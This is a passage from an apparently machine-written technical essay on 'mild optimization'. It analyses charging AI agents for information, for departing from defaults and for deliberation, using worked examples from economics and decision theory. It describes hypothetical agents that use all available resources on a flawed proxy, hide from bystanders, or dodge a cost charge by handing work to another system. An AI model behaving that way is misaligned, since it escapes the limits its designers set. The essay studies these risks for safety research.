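# Charging an agent for information and deliberation as a way to make it optimize mildly

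## Why one would want an agent that does not try too hard

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes, so that errors in the stated goal do less damage. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the stock example of an advanced AI agent asked to paint one car pink. A mild agent paints the car and stops, while one that optimizes as hard as it can might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars if that improves its score in the twentieth decimal place. Several proposals for making an agent mild penalize it for gathering information, for departing from a default way of behaving, or for thinking. It is disputed whether such an agent is really mild or still optimizes as hard as it can, with the penalties counted in its score.

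An agent with a modest goal can still try too hard. Suppose its utility (the number by which it ranks outcomes) is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. The agent is uncertain about what its actions will do, so it ranks plans by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Here that is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, the probability that at least one car ends up pink. The agent therefore prefers a plan with p = 0.9999 to one with p = 0.999, and it can nearly always do something more to raise p, such as adding another coat, guarding the car, or preparing a spare car in case something is wrong with the first. According to Arbital, if for every plan there is a better one that takes a little more energy, the agent will use up all the energy there is. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor,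 Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example, in which a system told to make only 1000 paperclips uses all its resources to make sure that there really are 1000 and that its sensors are not at fault.

Now suppose we charge the agent 0.001 of utility per unit of effort, and each unit cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. One unit then gives p = 0.9, two give 0.99, three give 0.999 and four give 0.9999. The third unit adds 0.009, which is more than the charge, but the fourth adds only 0.0009, which is less, so the agent stops at 0.999. The attraction of this approach is that nobody has to tell the agent what counts as enough.

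### How small errors in a goal become large ones

Endless effort would merely be expensive if the agent had the right goal. What it usually has is a proxy utility: the utility function that its designers managed to write down, which may differ from what they want. A nearly right proxy gives nearly right results under one condition. Let V be the true utility and U the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε on any option. Let a be the option that maximises U, and b the option that is really best. Then

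V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε ≥ U(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

and the agent loses at most 2ε however hard it optimizes. The catch is that the error has to be small everywhere. Designers can check only the cases they think of testing. A policy that strong optimization turns up may lie well outside those cases, and the error there may be larger.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The paper describes four ways this happens. In the regressional case, the proxy is noisy, so a coach who picks basketball players by height gets a team somewhat worse than its height suggested. In the causal case, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, which is why carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. In the extremal case, the best-scoring options lie outside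 the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. In the adversarial case, another agent manipulates the proxy. These tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger. Mild optimization is mostly a hope of never reaching the last two, but their late appearance also means that tests of a weak agent will not reveal them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model in which the damage comes late. A platform ranks posts for its users, and its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention is finite, the sum of the squares of these four quantities cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take effort and money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only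 revenue and engagement in the proxy.

Suppose the two attributes in the proxy start at 1 each and the two left out start at 7 each, so true utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. As the system shifts attention towards what the proxy counts, true utility rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes equal 5 and the proxy is 10. It then falls, returning to 16 when the attributes in the proxy are at 7, the omitted ones are at 1, and the proxy is 14. If the omitted attributes can go as low as zero, the proxy's maximum is about 14.14, and true utility there is also about 14.14, below where it began. The last one per cent increase in the proxy therefore reduces true utility by more than a tenth.

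In this toy example, true utility can fall only so far. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under two conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives true utility below any given level. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states with at least a given level of true utility must form a closed and bounded set, so that no attribute can go to infinity while utility stays at or above that level. As remedies, they propose letting people revise the proxy at intervals and having the agent avoid large impacts. The toy example is also a reason to optimize mildly, because an agent that stopped at a proxy score of 10 would have done as well as possible.

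*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle, because under strong optimization true utility may well fall as the proxy rises, and one cannot locate in advance the point where this begins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) disagrees, arguing that optimizing less strongly restricts an agent's planning across the board and would lose too much performance for the safety gained. No measurement supports that judgement, and it concerns limits that apply uniformly. A charge for information and deliberation leaves the agent free to put more effort into decisions where effort helps more. This is an advantage, but also a reason to worry about what the agent will do when the stakes are high.

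### Three ways of choosing

A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts an option that reaches its aspiration level, the level it counts as good enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon's first answer is that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to take or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then takes the first one that is good enough.

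Simon's seller scores offers as 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory), the same utility function that sends the pink-car agent to extremes. The seller stops because of the rule of taking the first satisfactory option. A simple utility function does not make an agent stop by itself, and much confusion about satisficing comes from conflating the utility function with the stopping rule.

A cost-sensitive optimizer maximises expected utility minus a charge. The car painter who was charged 0.001 per unit of effort is an example. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.999, trying plans in order of effort, would have settled on the same plan, so an observer of that single job could not tell the two apart. But the satisficer stops because it has reached a level fixed beforehand, while the cost-sensitive optimizer stops because the next improvement would add less to expected utility than to the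 charge.

### One coin and three quantities

A charge needs a meter, and most of the literature takes its meters from information theory. A coin is enough to explain them.

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit using base-2 logarithms, or 0.693 nats using natural logarithms. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its outcome is less uncertain.

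Mutual information measures how much the agent's choice depends on the state of the world. Suppose an agent glimpses a fair coin through frosted glass and names the correct side nine times in ten, whichever side is up. An onlooker who cannot see the coin has 1 bit of uncertainty about it before hearing the agent's answer and 0.469 bits afterward. The mutual information between the answer and the coin is the difference, 0.531 bits.

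Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new probability distribution p has moved from an old one q, and equals Σ p log(p/q). Suppose the default is to call heads half the time. An agent that never looks at the coin but calls heads nine times in ten has moved 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits from that default. Its mutual information with the coin is zero, because its calls don't depend on how the coin lies. The agent behind the glass still calls heads half the time, so its overall frequencies have not moved, but its calls carry 0.531 bits about the coin.

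The same number appears twice because mutual information is itself an average KL divergence, between the agent's distribution of actions in each state of the world and its overall distribution of actions.

### Three things to charge for

The first possible charge is on information about the world. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review a large economic literature in which the agent maximises

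expected utility − λ × (mutual information between action and state)

where λ is the price of information, the utility the agent pays per nat. Such an agent looks closely where looking helps and stays vague elsewhere. The meter suits some costs better than others. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, has a drug company's chief executive who might order a clinical trial, or might step outside to see whether it is raining. If the answers are equally likely beforehand, each yields one bit. Their costs are nothing alike. A price per bit fits the attention an agent gives to facts already in front of it, and fits badly the cost of going out to discover new ones.

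A designer can also penalize an agent for departing from a default. The agent then maximizes expected utility minus λ times the KL divergence of its choices from a default distribution, which gives the probability that it would choose each option before any optimization. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) uses an objective of this form, with the agent's prior as the default. For the pink car, the default might be the ways painters usually do such a job. Choosing with certainty a plan that has a default probability of one in a thousand incurs a penalty of 6.9λ. For a one-in-a-million plan, the penalty is 13.8λ, only twice as much, because it grows with the logarithm of the improbability.

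A designer can also charge the agent for thinking. In the simplest version, the agent generates plans one after another and incurs a fixed cost c for each plan it generates and evaluates, so n plans cost c × n. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, gives a more general treatment in which a bounded agent trades the utility of an action against the resources needed to find it. They justify this trade-off by physics, since processing information always requires a physical process. As the resource cost goes to zero, their agent becomes an ordinary maximiser. In Ortega and Braun's later work, the cost is again a KL divergence from a prior, so the same formula can represent either departure from habit or the effort of search. These two quantities can differ for a given agent, because a strange plan may be easy to find.

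All three are attempts to penalise a system for optimizing too hard. Taylor and colleagues could not say how to do this in 2016, because it was not clear how to measure optimization.

### Three tests of mildness

People mean at least three things when they call an agent "mild". They may mean that it uses few resources, such as energy, money or computation, that it stops once the result is good enough, or that its behaviour stays close to what is usual for the task.

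An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Arbital describes an AI that builds a second AI to do the hard optimizing because this is less work, which is thrifty but not at all ordinary. A satisficer passes the test of sufficiency, but the first plan it finds that meets its aspiration level may be extreme. An agent that ran a data centre for a year to work out how a typical painter would hold the brush, and then painted the car that way, would be ordinary in its behaviour but not thrifty.

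A charge for thinking is meant to make an agent think sparingly, while a charge for departure is meant to keep its behavior ordinary. A charge for information is harder to classify, because it saves attention but an agent that knows little can still do something drastic. None of the three charges specifies a level that counts as enough. If a charged agent passes the test of sufficiency, it does so indirectly, by reaching a point where further gains are not worth the charge.

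Low impact, which means changing little in the world besides the car, is different from mildness, which is about how hard the agent optimizes its objective. An agent penalized for impact can still work very hard to minimize the penalty. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it.

### Where the ideas came from

Simon described the aspiration level in 1955 and soon used the word "satisfice" for settling on an option that meets it. He also noted that if one could measure both the pay-off and the cost of discovering options, one could rank options by a weighted sum of the two and define an optimal degree of persistence. He set this aside because real organisms generally do not know those costs. Economists returned to costly information with Sims (2003), *Implications of rational inattention*, where actions can depend on observations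 only through a channel of finite capacity. Much of the later work replaced this hard cap with a cost. In AI alignment, most of the proposals date from the mid-2010s. Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing in 2014, and in 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of a default distribution. A year later, Taylor and colleagues included mild optimization in a list of eight research problems. GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization* collection includes a 2019 post by Linda Linsefors on a penalty for time and a 2022 post by Megan Kinniment on mild behaviour in agents that are part of their own environment.

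## Charging for information: rational inattention and the entropy cost

When an agent pays for departing from a default distribution, one can work out exactly how it will behave. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, do this for an agent with a finite set of options. Each option x has a utility U(x) and a default probability p₀(x). The agent chooses new probabilities p(x) to maximise

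Σ p(x) U(x) − λ Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

which is expected utility minus λ times the KL divergence from the default. The best choice is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(U(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) exp(U(x)/λ)

and Z simply makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why nothing does better, call these probabilities p*(x). Taking logarithms gives U(x) = λ ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + λ ln Z. If we put this in place of U(x) in the objective, the default cancels out and what remains is

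λ ln Z − λ Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p*(x))

The first term does not depend on p. The second is λ times a KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when p and p* are the same. So the agent does best by choosing p*, which leaves it λ ln Z after the charge.

The effect on the pink-car agent is easiest to see in odds. For any two options x and y,

p(x)/p(y) = (p₀(x)/p₀(y)) × exp((U(x) − U(y))/λ)

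Suppose an ordinary paint job succeeds with probability 0.99, while an extreme plan, with guards and a spare car, succeeds with probability 0.9999. By default, the agent takes the extreme plan a thousand times less often than the ordinary one. A maximiser would take the extreme plan every time. At λ = 0.5, the charged agent multiplies the default odds of the extreme plan by exp(0.0099/0.5), or about 1.02, so it takes that plan about 1.02 times for every thousand ordinary jobs. λ would have to fall to about 0.0014 before the two plans were equally likely. This is the best case for the view that charging an agent makes it optimize mildly, because a tiny gain in the score no longer determines which plan it takes.

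As λ approaches zero, the agent puts all its probability on the best option that the default allows, as a maximiser would. Its choice probabilities approach the default as λ grows without limit. Over this range, its expected utility minus the entropy penalty falls from the utility of the best option to the average utility of the default. An option with zero probability under the default stays at zero for any λ, so a designer can rule out an option by excluding it from the default.

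All of this assumes that the default stays fixed. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* applies a charge of this kind to the Australian housing market, and its framework allows each round of decisions to become the prior for the next. That may be a sensible way to model people's habits, but it would make an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly less mild each time. After n rounds the probabilities are proportional to p₀(x) exp(nU(x)/λ), so the agent behaves as though the price were λ/n. After about 350 jobs, the car painter at λ = 0.5 would be as likely to choose the extreme plan as the ordinary one.

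### Why the charge is logarithmic

A designer could penalize departures in many other ways, for instance by the sum of the squared changes in probability. Ortega and Braun argue for the logarithm from three postulates. They treat a decision as a narrowing of possibilities, from knowing only that B holds to knowing that A holds as well. First, the cost of this narrowing is a real number that depends only on the probability of A given B. Second, costs add, so narrowing in two steps has the same total cost as narrowing in one. Third, reaching a less probable event costs more.

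These are enough to fix the form of the cost. Over successive steps, probabilities multiply while costs add, so the cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The only functions that satisfy this and increase as p falls are positive multiples of −ln p. For example, halving the possibilities twice costs the same as cutting them to a quarter once. The cost of moving an option from probability p₀ to p is the difference between two such logarithms, and the average of this cost over options, weighted by their new probabilities, is the KL divergence.

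Ortega and Braun also illustrate the charge physically, with a single gas molecule in a box. Using a piston to push the molecule into a fraction p of the volume at constant temperature takes work −kT ln p, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting a coin, a door or a railway carriage to one of two positions fixes the same number of bits, but the energy per bit differs for each. So the analogy supports the logarithmic form of the charge, but a designer still has to choose λ.

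The first postulate is the easiest to dispute, because it ignores effort. Under it, two options with the same default probability cost the same to reach, even if one is much harder to find. A price per bit had the same problem with Sims's clinical trial. Ortega and Braun also relate λ to the number of options an agent samples before it stops, which turns the same formula into a rough model of search.

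### When the default is the agent's own average behaviour

Rational inattention charges an agent for how much its choice depends on the state of the world. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) study an agent that must pick one of several actions without knowing their payoffs. The agent first chooses what signal to receive, then observes it and acts. It can choose any signal, such as one that is precise about a single action and uninformative about the rest. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. They motivate this cost with yes-or-no questions. If every question costs the same, the cost of a signal is proportional to the expected number of questions needed to produce it.

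An agent that acts the same way on two different signals has paid for a distinction it does not use. It could merge the two signals, save some of the cost and lose nothing. In the best strategy, therefore, each action goes with just one signal, and one can leave signals out and describe the agent by the probability of each action in each state. If action i pays vᵢ in state v, that probability is

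P(i | v) = P₀(i) exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P₀(j) exp(vⱼ/λ)

This is Ortega and Braun's formula, except that P₀(i) is now the agent's own probability of taking action i, averaged over all the states. If the actions look alike beforehand, P₀ is uniform and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, a standard statistical model of choice.

Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, shows how closely the two charges are related. Mutual information is the smallest average KL divergence that one can obtain by varying the default. An agent that pays for mutual information is thus in the position of one that pays for departures but may pick whichever default makes its bill smallest. For any fixed default q,

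average KL divergence from q = mutual information + KL divergence of average behaviour from q

A charge on information penalizes the agent only for responding to the state, while a charge for departing from a fixed default also penalizes it for changing how often it takes each action overall.

The missing term matters most when the price is high. As λ grows without limit, an agent with a fixed default follows that default. A rationally inattentive agent learns nothing but still maximises, taking the action with the highest expected payoff under its prior beliefs. If it believes from the start that filling galaxies with pink cars has the highest expected utility, charging it for information will not stop it, however high the price.

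In Sims's 2003 model, the agent has a fixed capacity for information and is not charged for using it. Matějka and McKay point out that their formula still describes any single decision of such an agent, except that λ is now the value of a little more capacity. The two models' predictions differ when the decision changes, because only an agent that is charged for information can acquire more of it when more is at stake.

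### Two states and a safe option

Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the agent earns 1 for guessing the right one and 0 otherwise. Nothing distinguishes the guesses beforehand, so P₀ is one half for each, and the agent is right with probability exp(1/λ)/(1 + exp(1/λ)). At λ = 0.5 this is 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. Such a guess carries 0.47 bits, or 0.33 nats, about the state. The charge for this information is 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.16, which leaves the agent an expected net reward of 0.72.

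Csaba uses the same example to show how the cost of information rises with accuracy. Guessing correctly with probability a requires a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + ln 2 nats of information, and the slope of this curve is ln(a/(1 − a)). At λ = 0.5, going from 87% to 88% accuracy costs 0.0097 and adds 0.01 to the expected payoff, so it is worthwhile. Going from 88% to 89% adds the same amount but costs 0.0102, so it is not. The slope becomes infinite as a approaches 1, so an agent charged this way never makes completely certain of anything, for any positive λ.

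Now add a safe option that pays s in both states. Let w be the probability, averaged over the states, that the agent guesses, divided evenly between the two guesses. Matějka and McKay prove that the best average probabilities are those that maximise the expected value of λ ln Σⱼ P₀(j) exp(vⱼ/λ). In this example the expression is the same in both states:

λ ln( w(1 + exp(1/λ))/2 + (1 − w) exp(s/λ) )

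The quantity inside the logarithm changes in a straight line with w, so the agent should set w to 1 or to 0. It guesses if (1 + exp(1/λ))/2 is larger than exp(s/λ), and takes the safe option if it is smaller. The switch comes at

s = λ ln((1 + exp(1/λ))/2)

which is 0.717 at λ = 0.5, exactly what the agent has left after paying when it guesses. If the safe option pays 0.71, the agent turns it down, buys 0.47 bits and guesses. If it pays 0.73, the agent takes it and buys nothing.

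| Price λ | Chance of a correct guess | Bits bought | Safe payoff above which it buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.999 | 0.93 |

An observer could mistake this agent for a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.72, but that level changes whenever the charge for information or the reward for a correct guess changes.

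The example also shows that a charge on information does not guard against a drastic plan that the proxy utility overrates. Suppose the third option is such a plan, wrongly scored at 1 in both states. The information-charged agent always takes it, because doing so requires no information. Now suppose that the agent is instead charged for departing from a fixed default, which gives the drastic plan a probability of one in a thousand and divides the rest equally between the two guesses. At the same price of 0.5 per nat, this agent takes the drastic plan less than twice in a thousand decisions. The whole difference in behavior comes from who sets the default.

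### Options the agent never considers

In the formula of Matějka and McKay, an action with P₀(i) = 0 has probability zero in every state, including those in which it would be the best thing to do. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, show that rational inattention leads agents to form consideration sets, meaning that they consider only some of the available options and ignore the others. An option i stays outside the set if the average over states of

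exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P₀(j) exp(vⱼ/λ)

is no more than 1. Roughly, the option does not do well enough, in enough states, against the mixture of actions that the agent already uses.

The guessing game gives a simple example if we remove the safe option and make one state more likely than the other. At λ = 0.5, an agent that starts out more than 88% sure of one state always guesses that state without gathering information, because 88% is as sure as it would choose to become at this λ. The other guess drops out of consideration, even though it may be right nearly 12% of the time.

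An agent of this kind can overlook a safe option, so we can't assume it will overlook strange and dangerous plans because they take too much study. In an example from Matějka and McKay, a traveller can take a train worth 0.5 for certain, or a red or a blue bus, each of which is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). If the correlation between the speeds of the buses is −0.4 and λ is 0.4, both buses are slow 15% of the time, and the train would then be the better choice. The traveller nevertheless never takes it, and spends all its attention on telling the buses apart. Which options the agent never chooses depends on payoffs and prior beliefs, and familiarity or safety matters only so far as the utility function reflects it.

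According to Caplin and colleagues, the options an agent considers in simple settings are the best ones taken individually, but in richer settings one has to work out the whole set together. This makes it hard for a designer to predict which options the agent will ignore. Matějka and McKay show that raising an option's payoff in some states, while leaving the other options unchanged, never makes the agent choose it less. So if the proxy overrates a bad option, the error can bring that option into consideration but cannot push it out.

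The buses also illustrate an advantage of using the agent's own behaviour as the default. Suppose a traveller takes the train half the time and the only bus half the time. Someone then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. With a uniform default over the listed options, the train's share falls to a third. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive agent treats the two buses as one and still takes the train half the time. A designer who fixes a default must decide what counts as a separate option. Otherwise, listing a drastic plan in a thousand slightly different versions could give it most of the default probability.

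### Testing the entropy cost on people

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, ran four laboratory experiments with students to test whether the entropy formula describes people's cost of attention. On each trial a subject saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit and no fee for looking, so anyone willing to count could find the right answer. In the experiments that varied the reward, Dean and Neligh paid subjects in points that raised their chance of winning a fixed prize, because expected utility is proportional to such points but may not be proportional to money.

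The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. One option paid 50 points for certain, and another paid somewhat less in the first state and slightly more in the second. With only these two options, subjects had little reason to count. Another version added a third option that paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second, which gave the 28 subjects a reason to find out the state. In the second state, they chose the second option 55.6% of the time when the third was available and 28.3% when it was not. Adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular if people receive a signal of fixed quality or if their tastes merely vary at random, but it can if they choose how much to learn.

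The second experiment was the guessing game described above, with 49 or 51 red balls as the two states. Fifty-two subjects played it 50 times at each of four rewards, from 5 to 95 points towards a prize of $40. If information costs λ per nat, the log odds of a correct answer should be proportional to the reward. We can then estimate λ from the accuracy at one reward and use it to predict the accuracy at the others.

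| Reward (points) | Observed accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the first row | Implied λ (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | 99.995% | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | 99.9999% | 86 |

The subjects became more accurate as the reward rose, which also counts against a fixed capacity, since that would have kept them from learning more. But their accuracy rose far more slowly than the entropy cost predicts. The entropy cost could fit the averages only if the price per nat rose twelvefold between the lowest reward and the highest.

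Averages can mislead because when people have different values of λ, their average accuracy rises more slowly with reward than the accuracy of one person with a typical value would. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each subject's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed accuracy rising significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts, and 8 showed it rising significantly faster. The rest showed no significant difference, so the entropy cost gives wrong predictions for many people but not for all.

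A third experiment, with 54 subjects, tested the prediction that an agent stops looking once it is sure enough. Each subject faced four versions of the task, in random order, in which the probability of one state was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. Dean and Neligh used the version with even odds to estimate how sure each person chose to become. In the other versions, subjects whose prior exceeded that level of confidence should have given the same answer on every trial. Between 27% and 35% of them did, compared with 0% to 13% of the others. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but most of the subjects who should have given only one answer still gave another at least once. The test is strict, since one stray answer in fifty trials counts as a failure.

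The fourth experiment gives the clearest evidence against the entropy cost. The number of red balls could take between 8 and 20 equally likely values around 50, and subjects had to decide which side of a cutoff it was on. Since only the side affected the payoff, an agent with an entropy cost would be equally accurate at 51 red balls and at 60. The 23 subjects made more mistakes near the cutoff, and their accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each additional ball of distance from it. The entropy cost doesn't predict this pattern because it depends only on probabilities, not on how hard two quantities are to tell apart.

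The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), reaches the same overall conclusion that attention responds to incentives, but not in the way a cost linear in entropy predicts. A designer can still impose an entropy charge on AI agents, since they need not copy human attention. But the experiments undermine the idea that such a charge describes the cost of thinking in general, and that any agent with limited resources would therefore be mild in the way the formula describes.

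### What other costs would change

Economists have tried to repair the entropy cost in two ways. The first is to change how quickly the total cost grows. Dean and Neligh fitted a cost of the form λ × (mutual information)^σ to their second experiment and estimated σ at 4.23, so each further bit adds much more to the cost than the one before. This lowered the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters, from 379 to 55. The second is to replace entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty, which did about equally well, at 56.

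A power like this lies between a constant price and a cap. Suppose the cost is proportional to (I/I₀)^σ, where I is the information the agent buys and I₀ is a reference amount. As σ increases, the cost falls toward zero for amounts below I₀ and rises without limit for amounts above it, so it acts more like a cap at I₀. People in these experiments behaved as though their costs were much of the way from a constant price to a cap.

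The second repair makes similar states harder to distinguish. A scheme due to the economists Hébert and Woodford charges the agent extra for telling apart neighbouring states, such as 50 and 51 red balls. On the fourth experiment this cut the misfit from 485 to 326. Neither repair can replace the other. When Dean and Neligh fitted the second and fourth experiments together, the extra charge for neighbouring states alone gave a misfit of 1690, no better than the 1689 of plain entropy. Adding the more flexible measure of uncertainty reduced it to 647.

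Caplin, Dean and Leahy (*Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, 2017) help explain why the entropy cost performs so badly when some states are harder to tell apart than others. They consider a broad family of costs, each measuring the expected change in some convex function of the agent's beliefs. Within that family, only the entropy cost makes an agent treat all states with the same payoffs alike. So a charge from this family can reflect how hard states are to tell apart only if it isn't the entropy cost.

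Changing the cost function can also remove a seemingly basic feature of the agent's behaviour, that it stops short of certainty. Csaba replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a generalization which approaches the KL divergence as its parameter α approaches 1. When α is greater than 1, the marginal cost of accuracy stays finite as the agent approaches certainty. In the guessing game with α = 2 and λ = 0.5, the agent acquires perfect information and is always right, whereas with the entropy cost and the same λ it is right 88% of the time. The agent learns more even though the Rényi cost is higher at every level of accuracy between a blind guess and certainty. Whether it stops short depends on how steeply the cost rises near certainty, so a designer can't predict this from the total cost alone.

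The theory rules out very little if the information cost can take any form. In the second experiment, it requires only that people pick each option more often when it is the right one and do not become less accurate as the reward rises, and 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of either condition. Dean and Neligh add that satisficing can be the best policy under a suitable information cost, which makes it a special case of the general theory. This supports the view that a cost can make a maximiser behave like a satisficer, but the result depends on choosing the right cost. In the slides for *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, Dean (2022) suggests that rational inattention best suits a choice among a few complicated options, while sequential search and satisficing best suit a choice among many simple ones, where the agent understands each option as soon as it looks and the main cost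 is looking at another.

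## Charging for thinking: when stopping early is the best plan

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) models sequential search with a slot machine. A player buys tickets at a fixed price, each with a random number between 0 and 1, and can cash in only the best one. An agent searching for a plan is in a similar position. It pays a cost per draw c to generate and evaluate each plan, then carries out the best one it has found.

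Suppose the best plan so far is worth b. A new draw beats it with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average when it does, so the expected gain from drawing again is (1 − b)²/2. The agent should draw again if this is more than c, and stop if it is less. It therefore stops as soon as b passes the stopping threshold

t = 1 − √(2c)

The agent only needs to look one draw ahead to decide whether to stop. The best plan found so far never gets worse, so the expected gain from another draw never rises. If the next draw isn't worth its cost, no later draw will be.

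At c = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One draw in five beats that, so on average the agent makes five draws and is charged 0.1. The plan it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves a net value of 0.8. At c = 0.005 the threshold is 0.9, the agent makes ten draws on average, and the net value is 0.9. If the charge per draw is more than 0.5, even the first draw is not worth making.

This is the best evidence that satisficing can fall out of maximising. At c = 0.02 the agent behaves, draw for draw, exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8, though nobody gave it that level. Any other level would leave it worse off:

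| Level at which the agent stops | Average number of draws | Average value of the plan | Net value at c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

An agent that held out for a plan in the top hundredth would spend twice as much on searching as the best possible plan is worth. The charged agent settles on a random plan from the best fifth, so it is at most five times as likely to choose any particular plan as an agent picking blindly.

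Kinniment stresses that the player "is still just maximising" and suggests that this may be an advantage. A satisficer or a quantilizer needs a special decision rule, which it might have reason to replace. The charged agent has no such reason, because rewriting itself to hold out for more would lower its own score. This argument for reflective stability assumes that the agent can't avoid the charge, for instance by handing its thinking to another system.

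The model also assumes that plans turn up at random, that the agent evaluates them perfectly, and that it knows how their values are distributed. Kinniment expects real agents to face a much messier problem, in which a charge may not have such a simple or safe effect. One difficulty is that choosing a plan and carrying it out both take computation. Charging for computation is easy enough. Kinniment's example is Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, in which a neural network controls how long it computes and training penalizes it for the time. But a general charge of this kind would favour plans that are simple to run as well as short searches, and a designer could not easily adjust one effect without the other.

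Such a charge might also lead an agent to switch itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent that has to solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to change its answers. Once the agent is confident enough in its answers, the charge for further checking exceeds the likely gain, and its best plan is to stop computing altogether. If the puzzles are too hard or the charge is too high, its best plan may be to give up at the start.

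### The value of one more thought

The expected gain from a draw, minus its cost, is a simple case of what AI researchers call the value of computation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing that computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops thinking and acts.

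An agent should compare stopping with the best way of continuing, because one step of thought may be useless by itself. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two actions. One is known to succeed half the time. The other is equally likely to have a success rate of one third or two thirds, and the agent can pay to simulate it. Suppose a success is worth 1, each simulation costs 0.005, and the first simulation fails. One more simulation can at best bring the second action level with the first, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops. But two successes in a row would make the second action the better choice. Planning to run a second simulation, and a third if the second succeeds, has an expected gain of 0.012 and an expected cost of 0.007.

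Looking one step ahead can therefore make an agent stop too early, when more thinking would still be worth the charge. Hay and colleagues prove that it never makes the agent think for too long, because an agent following the one-step rule keeps thinking only when it would also do so under the best policy.

Charging a price c for each computation limits how much the agent thinks on average. According to Hay and colleagues, the expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is what the agent would expect to gain from knowing every option's worth before choosing. In the ticket model nothing is worth more than 1, so at c = 0.02 the agent can't average more than 50 draws, and it actually averages five.

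No such limit applies to a single run. If an agent has made fifty draws without passing 0.8, its charges already total 1, as much as the best possible plan is worth. It still draws again, because stopping would not recover those charges and the next draw is as promising as the first. About one run in 70,000 gets this far. To rule out such runs, a designer has to add a deadline or a budget, which Hay and colleagues treat as a separate constraint.

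### Choosing a program instead of an action

Drawing tickets is a very simple kind of thinking. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, offer a general framework in which the agent chooses a Turing machine, meaning a program for an idealised computer, and the program chooses the action. In state of the world s and on input t, a program M produces an output O(M, s, t) and has a complexity C(M, s, t). The complexity can stand for running time, memory, the size of the program or the difficulty of finding it. The agent picks the program that maximises

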